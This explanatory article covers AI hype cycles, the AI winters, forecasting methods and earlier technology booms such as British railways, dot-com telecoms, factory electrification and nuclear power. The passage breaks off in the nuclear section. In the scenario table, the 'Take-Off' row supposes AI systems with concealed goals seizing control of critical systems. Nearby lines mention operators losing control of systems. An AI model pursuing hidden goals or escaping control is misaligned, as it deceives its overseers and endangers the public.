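# Technology hype, disillusionment and forecasts of where AI is heading

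## What hype and disillusionment are, and which outcomes are at issue for AI

Hype means public expectations that run well ahead of what a technology can do at the time. Disillusionment is the fall in expectations, and often in funding, after results disappoint. The consulting firm Gartner publishes a standard curve of this sequence, called the hype cycle, with a peak, a trough and an eventual plateau. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through both hype and disillusionment, including the "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply after unmet promises.

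Expectations of AI have risen again since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, this time with far more money behind them. Some observers expect another disappointment, after which AI will settle into a limited niche. Others expect AI to cause serious harm. These predictions concern different questions, and both could turn out to be right, but people often treat them as rivals in public debate and take any sign of disappointment as evidence against serious harm.

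### Hype and Amara's law

Scholars define hype differently. The philosopher Placani, cited in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), defines it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". This definition concerns what systems can do now, which anyone with access can check. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) focuses on the future, describing hype as exaggerated promises that create confidence, attract investment and make a technology look inevitable. Disappointment often follows. On this account, hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not, so knowing that a technology is hyped is not enough to predict how it will turn out.

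Belsunces Gonçalves also proposes the term "deep hype" for promises about a distant and vaguely dated future. One example is the promise that civilisation will be transformed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as people. Ordinary hype fades quickly because customers soon find out whether the product works, but a promise without a date can attract attention and money for much longer because nobody can show that it has failed. This is a fair point about incentives, but it does not settle whether the promise is false, since a forecast that nobody can yet check may still come true.

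The best-known saying on the subject comes from Roy Amara, an American researcher and president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. Amara's law holds that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978, while Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that the occasion is unclear and that colleagues remember Amara making the point in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already in circulation in 1965, when the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that said much the same but compared one year with five or ten.

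Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of technology, explains both halves of the law. Engineers design a product for a well-defined problem, but it then has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, staff training and people's existing work habits. These frictions are dull and easy to leave out, so early forecasts predict change too soon. Over longer periods, firms overcome the frictions, copy each other's successes and build new businesses on the technology, and these effects accumulate in ways that no single forecaster could have worked out in advance.

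Digital music went through both stages. MP3 compression made it practical to send songs over networks, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted to get music this way, but there were not yet licences or workable payment models for it. Revenues fell, lawsuits followed, and an observer could reasonably have concluded then that the technology's importance had been exaggerated. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how the industry produces, distributes and sells music.

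The law has limits as a forecasting tool. It does not define the length of the short run or the long run, which makes it hard to refute. People tend to quote it about technologies that succeeded, and it offers no way to tell during a slump whether a technology will succeed. It also does not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so an underestimated long-run effect could be a harm.

### Four quantities that move separately

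Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "overhyped" comes from treating four things as one. Expectations are what people believe a technology will do, and investment is the money they commit to it. Capability is what the technology can actually do, and use is how far people and organisations have adopted it. They influence each other, but any of them can rise while another falls.

Amazon's experience in 2000 shows that a crash in share prices need not mean that the underlying technology has failed. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001), written after the crash in internet shares, reported that the online retailer's shares had lost more than 80% of their value in a year. Over 2000, its customers increased from 14 million to 20 million, and its sales rose from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion, up about 68%. Its operating loss, on the company's adjusted measure, shrank from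 26% of fourth-quarter sales to 6%. Investors' expectations had collapsed while use kept growing. The letter is the company's own account, however, and Amazon survived when many other internet firms did not.

Share prices are a poor gauge of capability too. In *Bubble Politics*, the AI policy writer Leicht observes that the stock market overreacted to R1, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and underreacted when OpenAI announced its o-series, which introduced a new way to improve results by using more computation on each answer. Leicht adds that some AI investments depend on mutually exclusive futures, so if one pays off, another must lose money. Many AI investments could therefore lose money even if AI advances rapidly and proves important.

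AI capability and adoption can also diverge. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), generally assumes that better systems will lead to wider adoption, but it allows that adoption could stay low despite high capability if access is scarce or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. Conversely, adoption could keep growing even after a marked slowdown in AI progress, as firms find new ways to build existing systems into their products and work.

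### The outcomes at issue

Three of the outcomes that forecasters discuss concern how far and how fast AI changes things.

Stagnation is the outcome in which capabilities stop improving much and AI stays useful only for a limited range of tasks. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a similar scenario. Adoption grows steadily, but beyond simple applications such as translation and content creation, each deployment needs customisation, security reviews and training. Private investors stop funding giant new training facilities when AI does not transform the economy. The first of four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) is "Progress stalls"; in the other three, progress slows, continues or accelerates.

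Gradual but large change is a different outcome from stagnation, although the two could look much alike over a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities.

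Rapid transformation is the outcome in which AI removes those bottlenecks itself. Kapoor and colleagues say that many heads of AI companies expect this outcome and predict a century of progress within a few years.

Serious harm is large-scale damage, up to human extinction, through misuse, accident, loss of human control or economic disruption. It describes what AI does to people, while the other three outcomes describe how quickly AI advances, so any of the three can occur with or without serious harm. The five scenarios for 2030 from the Government Office for Science illustrate this.

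| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Security measures contain most harms; job losses stay within certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Widespread malicious use; operators sometimes lose control of systems |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Systems are mostly secure; many new jobs appear |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Systems are generally safe, but unemployment reaches recession levels |
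| Take-Off | Accelerates | Systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems |

The scenarios in the first two rows both have the lowest score for capability and include a market correction in 2028, so a sceptic about AI would have been largely right in either. They differ in who has the technology. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download and modify have nearly caught up with the best proprietary ones, users can easily remove the safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

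The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities, so the table shows only which combinations its experts found coherent, not how likely they are. Even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, so Slow Burn and Open Frontier are scenarios of slower progress rather than strict stagnation.

### Hype and danger together

Several writers have nonetheless presented the matter as a choice between dangers. The technology investor McNamee (2026), in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, dismisses the idea that rogue technology will kill people and calls the financial bubble the real danger. The LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* argues that the real risk to American workers is a bubble, not automation. An earlier essay in Scientific American responded to a 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by hundreds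 of industry leaders, by calling such warnings hype and naming wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threats.

Each of these writers rejects one danger but warns of another that would need little or no further technical progress. Tools already on the market caused the harms described in the Scientific American essay, though most of those harms are too small to count as "serious harm" here. A bust could also do damage. Selfridge, in *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, cites a Bank of England warning that a fall in AI share prices could reduce UK output by 2.2%. The Government Office for Science judges that AI could do significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements", through cyberattacks, the misuse of scientific capabilities, systems operating outside human control or human dependence on AI.

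AI can also be overhyped today and dangerous later. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. The claim about trajectory may be wrong, but evidence that people expect too much of this year's products would not refute it, because systems could be much more capable in five years.

The either/or framing is partly right, because some harms, above all a loss of control over systems that outperform human experts, become more likely as capability grows. Evidence of stagnation should therefore lower anyone's estimate of those harms. How much it should lower the estimate of serious harm overall depends on the harms that remain even if AI stagnates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 40% chance of stagnation and puts the chance of serious harm at 5% if AI stagnates and 15% if it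 does not. The overall chance is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%, or 11%. If the forecaster raises the chance of stagnation to 60%, the overall chance of serious harm drops only to 9%.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

At the end of 2026 three of the four quantities are high and the fourth, expectations, is in dispute. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by the research group METR of the longest software task that a leading model can complete about half the time. Measured by how long the task takes a person, this rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. The same office reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith,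 2026) summarises the latest findings of an international expert panel that reports every five years. The panel finds that AI is already transforming software development, the creative industries and mathematics, which people had thought AI could not reach. It also finds that recent advances came from training on ever more data with ever more computing power, that this strategy is running into constraints, and that developers are shifting towards models that reason for longer before answering. In the panel's view, few people predicted where AI would be today. Investors have meanwhile grown wary. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November survey by Bank of America in which a record net 38% of fund managers (those who see too much investment minus those who see too little) said that companies were overinvesting. In the same survey, 52% thought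 that one or more of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure would announce spending cuts in the next half-year.

### Base rates, calibration and the kinds of evidence

Forecasters who draw on past cases usually begin with a base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which an outcome occurred. If 20 technologies went through a boom and a slump, and 5 of them never grew beyond a niche, the base rate of ending in a niche is 25%. The set of comparable cases is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. If only 8 of the 20 had reached mass use before their slump, and 1 of those 8 ended in a niche, a forecaster who thinks AI belongs with the 8 would start from 12.5% instead of 25%, with no new information about AI.

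Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 70% chance and 35 occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if only 20 occur, the forecaster was overconfident. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it cannot be done with a single event such as human extinction, which would also leave no one to check the forecast.

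Different questions about AI's future call for different kinds of evidence. Histories of earlier booms can show how a slump ended or became permanent, but they cover too few cases to give a dependable frequency. Counts across many technologies can give one, to the extent that the reference class is sound. Models of how people form expectations help explain why forecasts overshoot, and scored forecasts show whether forecasters have expected too much or too little of AI. Capability measurements help show whether progress is slowing, and economic data help show whether use and earnings are catching up with investment. Incidents and safety tests show what kinds of harm AI systems have caused or could cause, but seldom how likely those harms are on a large scale. Researchers use surveys of experts and forecasters to estimate those probabilities, but the estimates are hard to check because the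 events have no close precedent.

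## AI's earlier booms and winters

AI had two booms before the present one, the first from the field's founding in 1956 to about 1973 and the second during most of the 1980s. People often cite them as proof that AI researchers keep promising human-level machines and failing to build them. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that view for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, by reading several histories of the field and tracing many famous predictions to their original texts.

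### What the founders predicted

Some of the first AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Simon added that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon gave no date for that forecast, but also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as Senator (2026) recalls in *Implications for AI Research*.

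In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means some time between 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he named 1978 as the likely date, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994, give or take ten years. He described the target a little differently each time, but the wait he expected had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24 in 1970.

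Marvin Minsky, another founder, made vaguer predictions. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

This confidence came partly from a belief that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. Early researchers therefore thought a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue eventually mastered chess, but it could not do anything else.

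### Misquotation and ordinary opinion

In the period's most quoted prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding passage is about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some open-ended problem solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

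Simon wrote that machines would be "technologically" able to do every job. The context was comparative advantage, which concerns who does which job at the lowest relative cost, so people can have it even when machines can do everything. That context therefore does not fully excuse his forecast. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, also quotes a bolder forecast Simon made the same year, that in "much less than 25 years" machines could replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations".

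Minsky may never have made his most quoted prediction. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with the journalist, said that the article contained imaginary quotations and described robot demonstrations that never happened. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky later recalled that he had expected AI in anything from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981.

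A survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. In 1973 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported the results of a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that (the figures are rounded). Nearly three-quarters expected a longer wait than the 20 years in Simon's famous line. Even so, 59% expected such a machine by 2022, and none existed by then. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

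### The sceptics, and Dreyfus above all

Well-informed people doubted the optimists at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do far more. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told the same panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, whose components worked in groups and no single one had a simple job. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, although they run on digital chips.

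In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most developed case against the standard method of the day, in which a program applied explicit rules to symbols and searched through the possibilities. Dreyfus argued that people do not think like this. A good chess player senses where on the board something important is happening, without counting out thousands of moves. A listener uses context to understand an ambiguous sentence without first listing every reading. Dreyfus predicted that programs without these abilities would solve small, tidy problems and then stall.

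Dreyfus was largely right about those methods. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed the report, but after reading it he judged most of its criticisms correct, and for roughly the right reasons. A later example is Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971), a program that answered complicated questions in English about a simulated table of toy blocks. Researchers hoped its techniques would extend to language in general, but they did not. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with the simulated blocks.

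Later systems nonetheless did things Dreyfus had doubted computers could do. Deep Blue won at chess largely through the kind of search he expected to reach a limit, and large language models use context to translate ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Read literally, those statements were wrong, but Muehlhauser thinks he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, Deep Blue is still a counterexample, but language models are not, because they learn from vast amounts of text and do not depend on hand-written rules of language. Dreyfus was largely right about how far one family of methods would go in the next decade or two, but he did not foresee what other methods, or far more computing power, would achieve.

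Muehlhauser guesses that an outsider who spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, but he concedes that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

### How the first boom ended

Machine translation failed first. The US government had backed it since 1954, when a computer translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences in a much-publicised demonstration, using a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1964 worried officials set up a review committee chaired by Pierce, the sceptic from Bell Labs. The committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect". The government, which had spent about $20 million, cancelled its funding. The Popular Science article *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes the historian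 John Hutchins, who wrote that research came "to a virtual end" for over a decade.

Neural networks lost their support soon afterwards. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the limits of perceptrons, simple networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold, which amounts to drawing one straight line between the yes cases and the no cases. It therefore cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If the four possible cases are the corners of a square, the two yes cases are at opposite corners, and no single line can separate them from the other two. Networks with more layers can compute it, but nobody yet had a good way to train them, and research funding dwindled to almost nothing.

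Military funding changed for reasons that had little to do with AI. Haigh writes that in the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly outspent all of AI's other funders worldwide combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, which didn't have to compete formally for it or commit to specific results. Techopedia puts a 1963 grant to MIT at $2.2 million. Congress then barred the agency from paying for research without a direct military use, a restriction known in histories of AI as the Mansfield Amendment. Popular Science dates it to 1969, while Haigh dates the ban on ARPA to 1973 and attributes it to Vietnam-era fears about the military's power over university research.

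A single report did most of the damage to AI research in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion, which he formed in two months of reading and conversation. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) endorsed work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. Lighthill saw little value in the research meant to unite these two areas into one science, which was mostly on robots. He wrote that "in no part of the field" had discoveries "produced the major impact that was then promised". Yet some scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

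Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has 10 options at every step must consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and 10 billion to look ten ahead, so faster computers bring only small gains. Programs avoided this problem only when their builders supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular task. One of Lighthill's best examples was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data.

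Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered its direction beforehand, and Haigh writes that its purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. Lighthill's argument holds up better than the process behind it, because the knowledge-heavy programs he singled out were the ones that later found customers. By one account, the government ended support for AI in all but two British universities.

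### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Historians disagree about when the first winter began, and even about whether there was one. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig date the "dose of reality" to 1966–1973. Others date the start of the winter to around 1973. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

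Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened. The AI special interest group of the main American association for computing had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suggests that the cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs.

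These membership numbers rule out a general loss of interest, but they cannot show that research funding held up everywhere. Expectations of human-level AI clearly fell. According to Muehlhauser, few experts seem to have discussed it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure.

### Expert systems

The second boom grew out of the approach Lighthill had praised in DENDRAL. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped build that program, set out to automate the judgement of specialists in one narrow field at a time.

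An expert system combines if-then rules about its subject with an inference engine, a general program that applies them. In the simplest design, the engine finds rules whose conditions match the facts of a case, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts and wrote the rules, then ran test cases, traced each mistake to the rules behind it and asked the experts what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

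The showpiece was R1, also known as XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. Its first release had 480 rules. By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, although Haigh calls that figure the company's boast and applies it to R1 and a related system combined. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year. Senator puts total investment in 1985 at about $1 billion.

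Fear of Japanese competition brought public money into AI. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme. In the United States, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the Defense Department spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.

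Researchers who remembered earlier disappointments grew uneasy. At the field's main American conference in 1984, a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some people already called the "AI Winter". In this scenario, within five years the military's self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation would fail, every start-up would collapse, and nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott did not think this likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

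The other panellists disagreed about the effects disappointment would have. Roger Schank, also of Yale, feared that large companies had staffed their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that when those groups produced little, executives would blame AI and tell senior defence officials so. John McDermott, who had designed R1, expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying. When an audience member asked which systems other than R1 were working successfully, McDermott named several but did not know how companies other than DEC were using them.

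### The collapse

Much of the worst case came true. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money towards high-speed numerical work. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire specialists, who were also scarce, to maintain it. By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few firms could afford that. The systems could not learn and gave unreliable answers to cases at the edge of their rules. They also tended to automate only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, as Senator notes, is a small part of a doctor's work, so automating it saved little.

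The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account Wilson (2025) summarises in *NLP Meets the World*, gives three causes for the winter of the 1980s:

- The US government had cut AI research funding in the 1970s, and the effect arrived five to ten years late because approved projects ran their course.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress, so the field got little credit for its successes.
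- The hardware needed to run AI programs quickly became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing order in research.

The first cause seems inconsistent with the large increase in funding after 1980, unless the earlier cuts had left too few trained people to fund. According to a remark from the 1984 panel, a DARPA representative had told Schank that the agency had more money than researchers to spend it on, which supports this explanation. The third cause also had a commercial side. Several firms sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, and cheaper general-purpose machines drove them out of the market.

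This winter was deeper than anything in the 1970s. Haigh finds that by 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Technical work continued, often under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Deep Blue's victory, automated fraud detection and the early revival of neural networks date from these years. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

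### Why the two booms do not make a pattern

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that the main attraction of the second boom was narrow, saleable products. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. In 1984, with enthusiasm near its height, a Fortune article said that the applications in which expert systems were likely to improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few". But there was also talk in Japan of intelligent computers, and Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading, a task that Lenat put at about 2,000 person-years.

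The technical failures differed too. In the 1960s the methods did not work beyond simplified problems. In the 1980s they worked well enough for some large firms, but most customers could not afford to keep them running.

Only the first AI boom tested predictions of human-level AI, and the early predicted dates were badly wrong. The expert-systems boom was hardly an attempt at human-level AI, so a forecaster who counts it as a second failure is miscounting. It is better evidence on whether companies will earn back what they spend on a technology that does useful work at a high cost.

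The lesson also depends on whether the forecast concerns a technique or the whole field. Expert systems settled into a niche as rule-processing features inside databases and other business software. AI research moved on to other methods, and neural networks, which had lost funding after 1969, became the basis of the present boom.

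## How booms in other technologies ended

AI has had only two earlier booms, too few to show how technology booms usually end, but other industries have had many. In some, investors lost heavily but the technology spread almost everywhere, while in others the technology worked but few people used it. Six well-known cases, from British railways to the metaverse, show different combinations of expectations, investment, capability and use.

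### British railways in the 1840s

The Railway Mania may have been the largest technology boom in history relative to the size of the economy. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reconstructs it from company records and the press. There was a real need for railways, because even on good roads coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine. A few early lines earned 10% a year, while long-term government debt paid about 3%.

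Britain's Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844 and 4,538 in 1846. Speculation peaked in the autumn of 1845, but lines took years to build, so spending peaked in 1847, at £43.9 million. That was 7.3% of GDP and more than twice what the country spent on its military.

Railway investors made a simple arithmetic mistake. Railways took in £6.1 million in 1845, and Odlyzko estimates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. That would have been over 10% of GDP and as much as the government collected in taxes. Revenue had more than doubled by 1852, to £15 million, but this was only a quarter of what investors needed. In 1850 the companies had £246 million of capital in their lines and took in £12.7 million, about 5% of that capital, before running costs.

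At the end of 1849, Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in the York and North Midland railway, originally priced at £50, had once risen to £120 and were now at £20. Railway companies kept building because a line would earn nothing unless they finished it. In 1850 they still spent £13.1 million, as much as in 1845, even though confidence was gone.

Hardly any railway lines went bankrupt, and nearly all stayed in service. The network grew from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 10,433 in 1860. Odlyzko thinks the benefits to users quite likely outweighed the losses to shareholders. Enthusiasts had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. Britain did eventually have more than 20,000 miles, but not until around the First World War, some 70 years later than they had expected.

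Investors remembered their losses, and *Railway mania of the 1860s* reports that nobody in Britain in 1860 wanted to invest in railways, although everybody wanted them built. Builders found other ways to raise money, and another boom followed. Within a few years it supplied about half of all the growth in mileage between 1860 and 1914, which implies a network of roughly 15,000 miles by 1870. The new investors did badly too. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, reports Odlyzko's view that it is debatable whether the gains to society in the 1860s outweighed the private losses. A bubble that leaves useful infrastructure behind therefore does not always benefit the public overall.

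### The internet and telecoms around 2000

The dot-com boom combined a rise in the share prices of internet companies, many of which had little revenue, with physical investment in networks. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology firms, peaked in March 2000, fell 78% by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Odlyzko puts the cost of new long-distance fibre-optic lines in the United States, and of the European auctions of radio spectrum for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, at around 100 billion dollars or euros each.

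The network builders relied on a false growth rate. As late as 2000, executives of the telecoms company WorldCom were saying that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew nearly thirteenfold a year. Its actual growth was closer to doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only 8-fold if it doubled yearly, so a network built for the claimed rate would be almost unused. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

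Much of the equipment that would have filled these networks with traffic did not exist yet or had reached few people. In 2000 only a few per cent of American adults had broadband at home, and a 3G licence was worth little until people had phones they wanted to use the web on. Home broadband spread during the following decade, and Apple released the iPhone in 2007. The share of American adults who were online rose from about half in 2000 to more than nine in ten by 2021. Online sales rose from about 1% of US retail sales to about 14% in 2020.

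Wang and Chen (2026) conclude in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that "real technology and inflated valuation can coexist". Pessimists also made bad forecasts. Odlyzko recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, but there turned out to be over 100 million.

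### Factory electrification

Electric power took decades to spread through factories, but it did not crash. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1900 steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machines in American factories, and motors less than 5%. By 1929 motors provided 78%.

The gain in productivity took even longer to appear. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

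The economic historian Paul David argued that owners had to rebuild their factories before they could benefit much from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

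The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This saved some energy, but energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Later, owners gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In the last stage, called unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and shut down one department without stopping the rest. Moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save far more than cheaper power.

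David explained the delay by saying that it did not pay to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for water and steam (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Architects and engineers also had to work out new designs for many kinds of factory, and electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. David's *Computer and Dynamo* used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. Productivity growth then picked up in the 1990s.

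The 1920s surge had another cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour just as electricity made that easier.

National figures cannot separate these causes, but records of individual factories can help. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used reports from North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that electrified might already have been better run, so Damron followed the same mills over time. Output and productivity rose in mills that electrified, relative to those that did not. Damron found no sign that electrified factories ran more night shifts, a benefit historians had proposed. Mills that had invested in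 water power were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, and individual owners and partnerships were slower than corporations. Being near a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres.

People who expect a large payoff from a disappointing technology often cite David's argument. It explains how a payoff can be delayed, but a technology that never pays off would also show no payoff at first. Unlike such technologies, electricity was used more and more throughout the delay, and its price eventually fell sharply.

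### Nuclear power

The phrase most often used to mock nuclear power comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 he told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the industry later said he meant fusion, on which the commission was doing secret research. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated this claim for the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence for it in Strauss's papers. The speech was about fission, the process used in today's reactors. Days after the speech, when a reporter asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", Strauss repeated the forecast and said it might soon come true.

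But Strauss had told the audience he was speaking for himself, and the power industry disliked the phrase. One utility president called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. An official forecast is better evidence of what planners expected. In 1972 the commission estimated the United States would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an article for the government's energy statistics agency, reported that actual capacity in May 1994 was 99 gigawatts.

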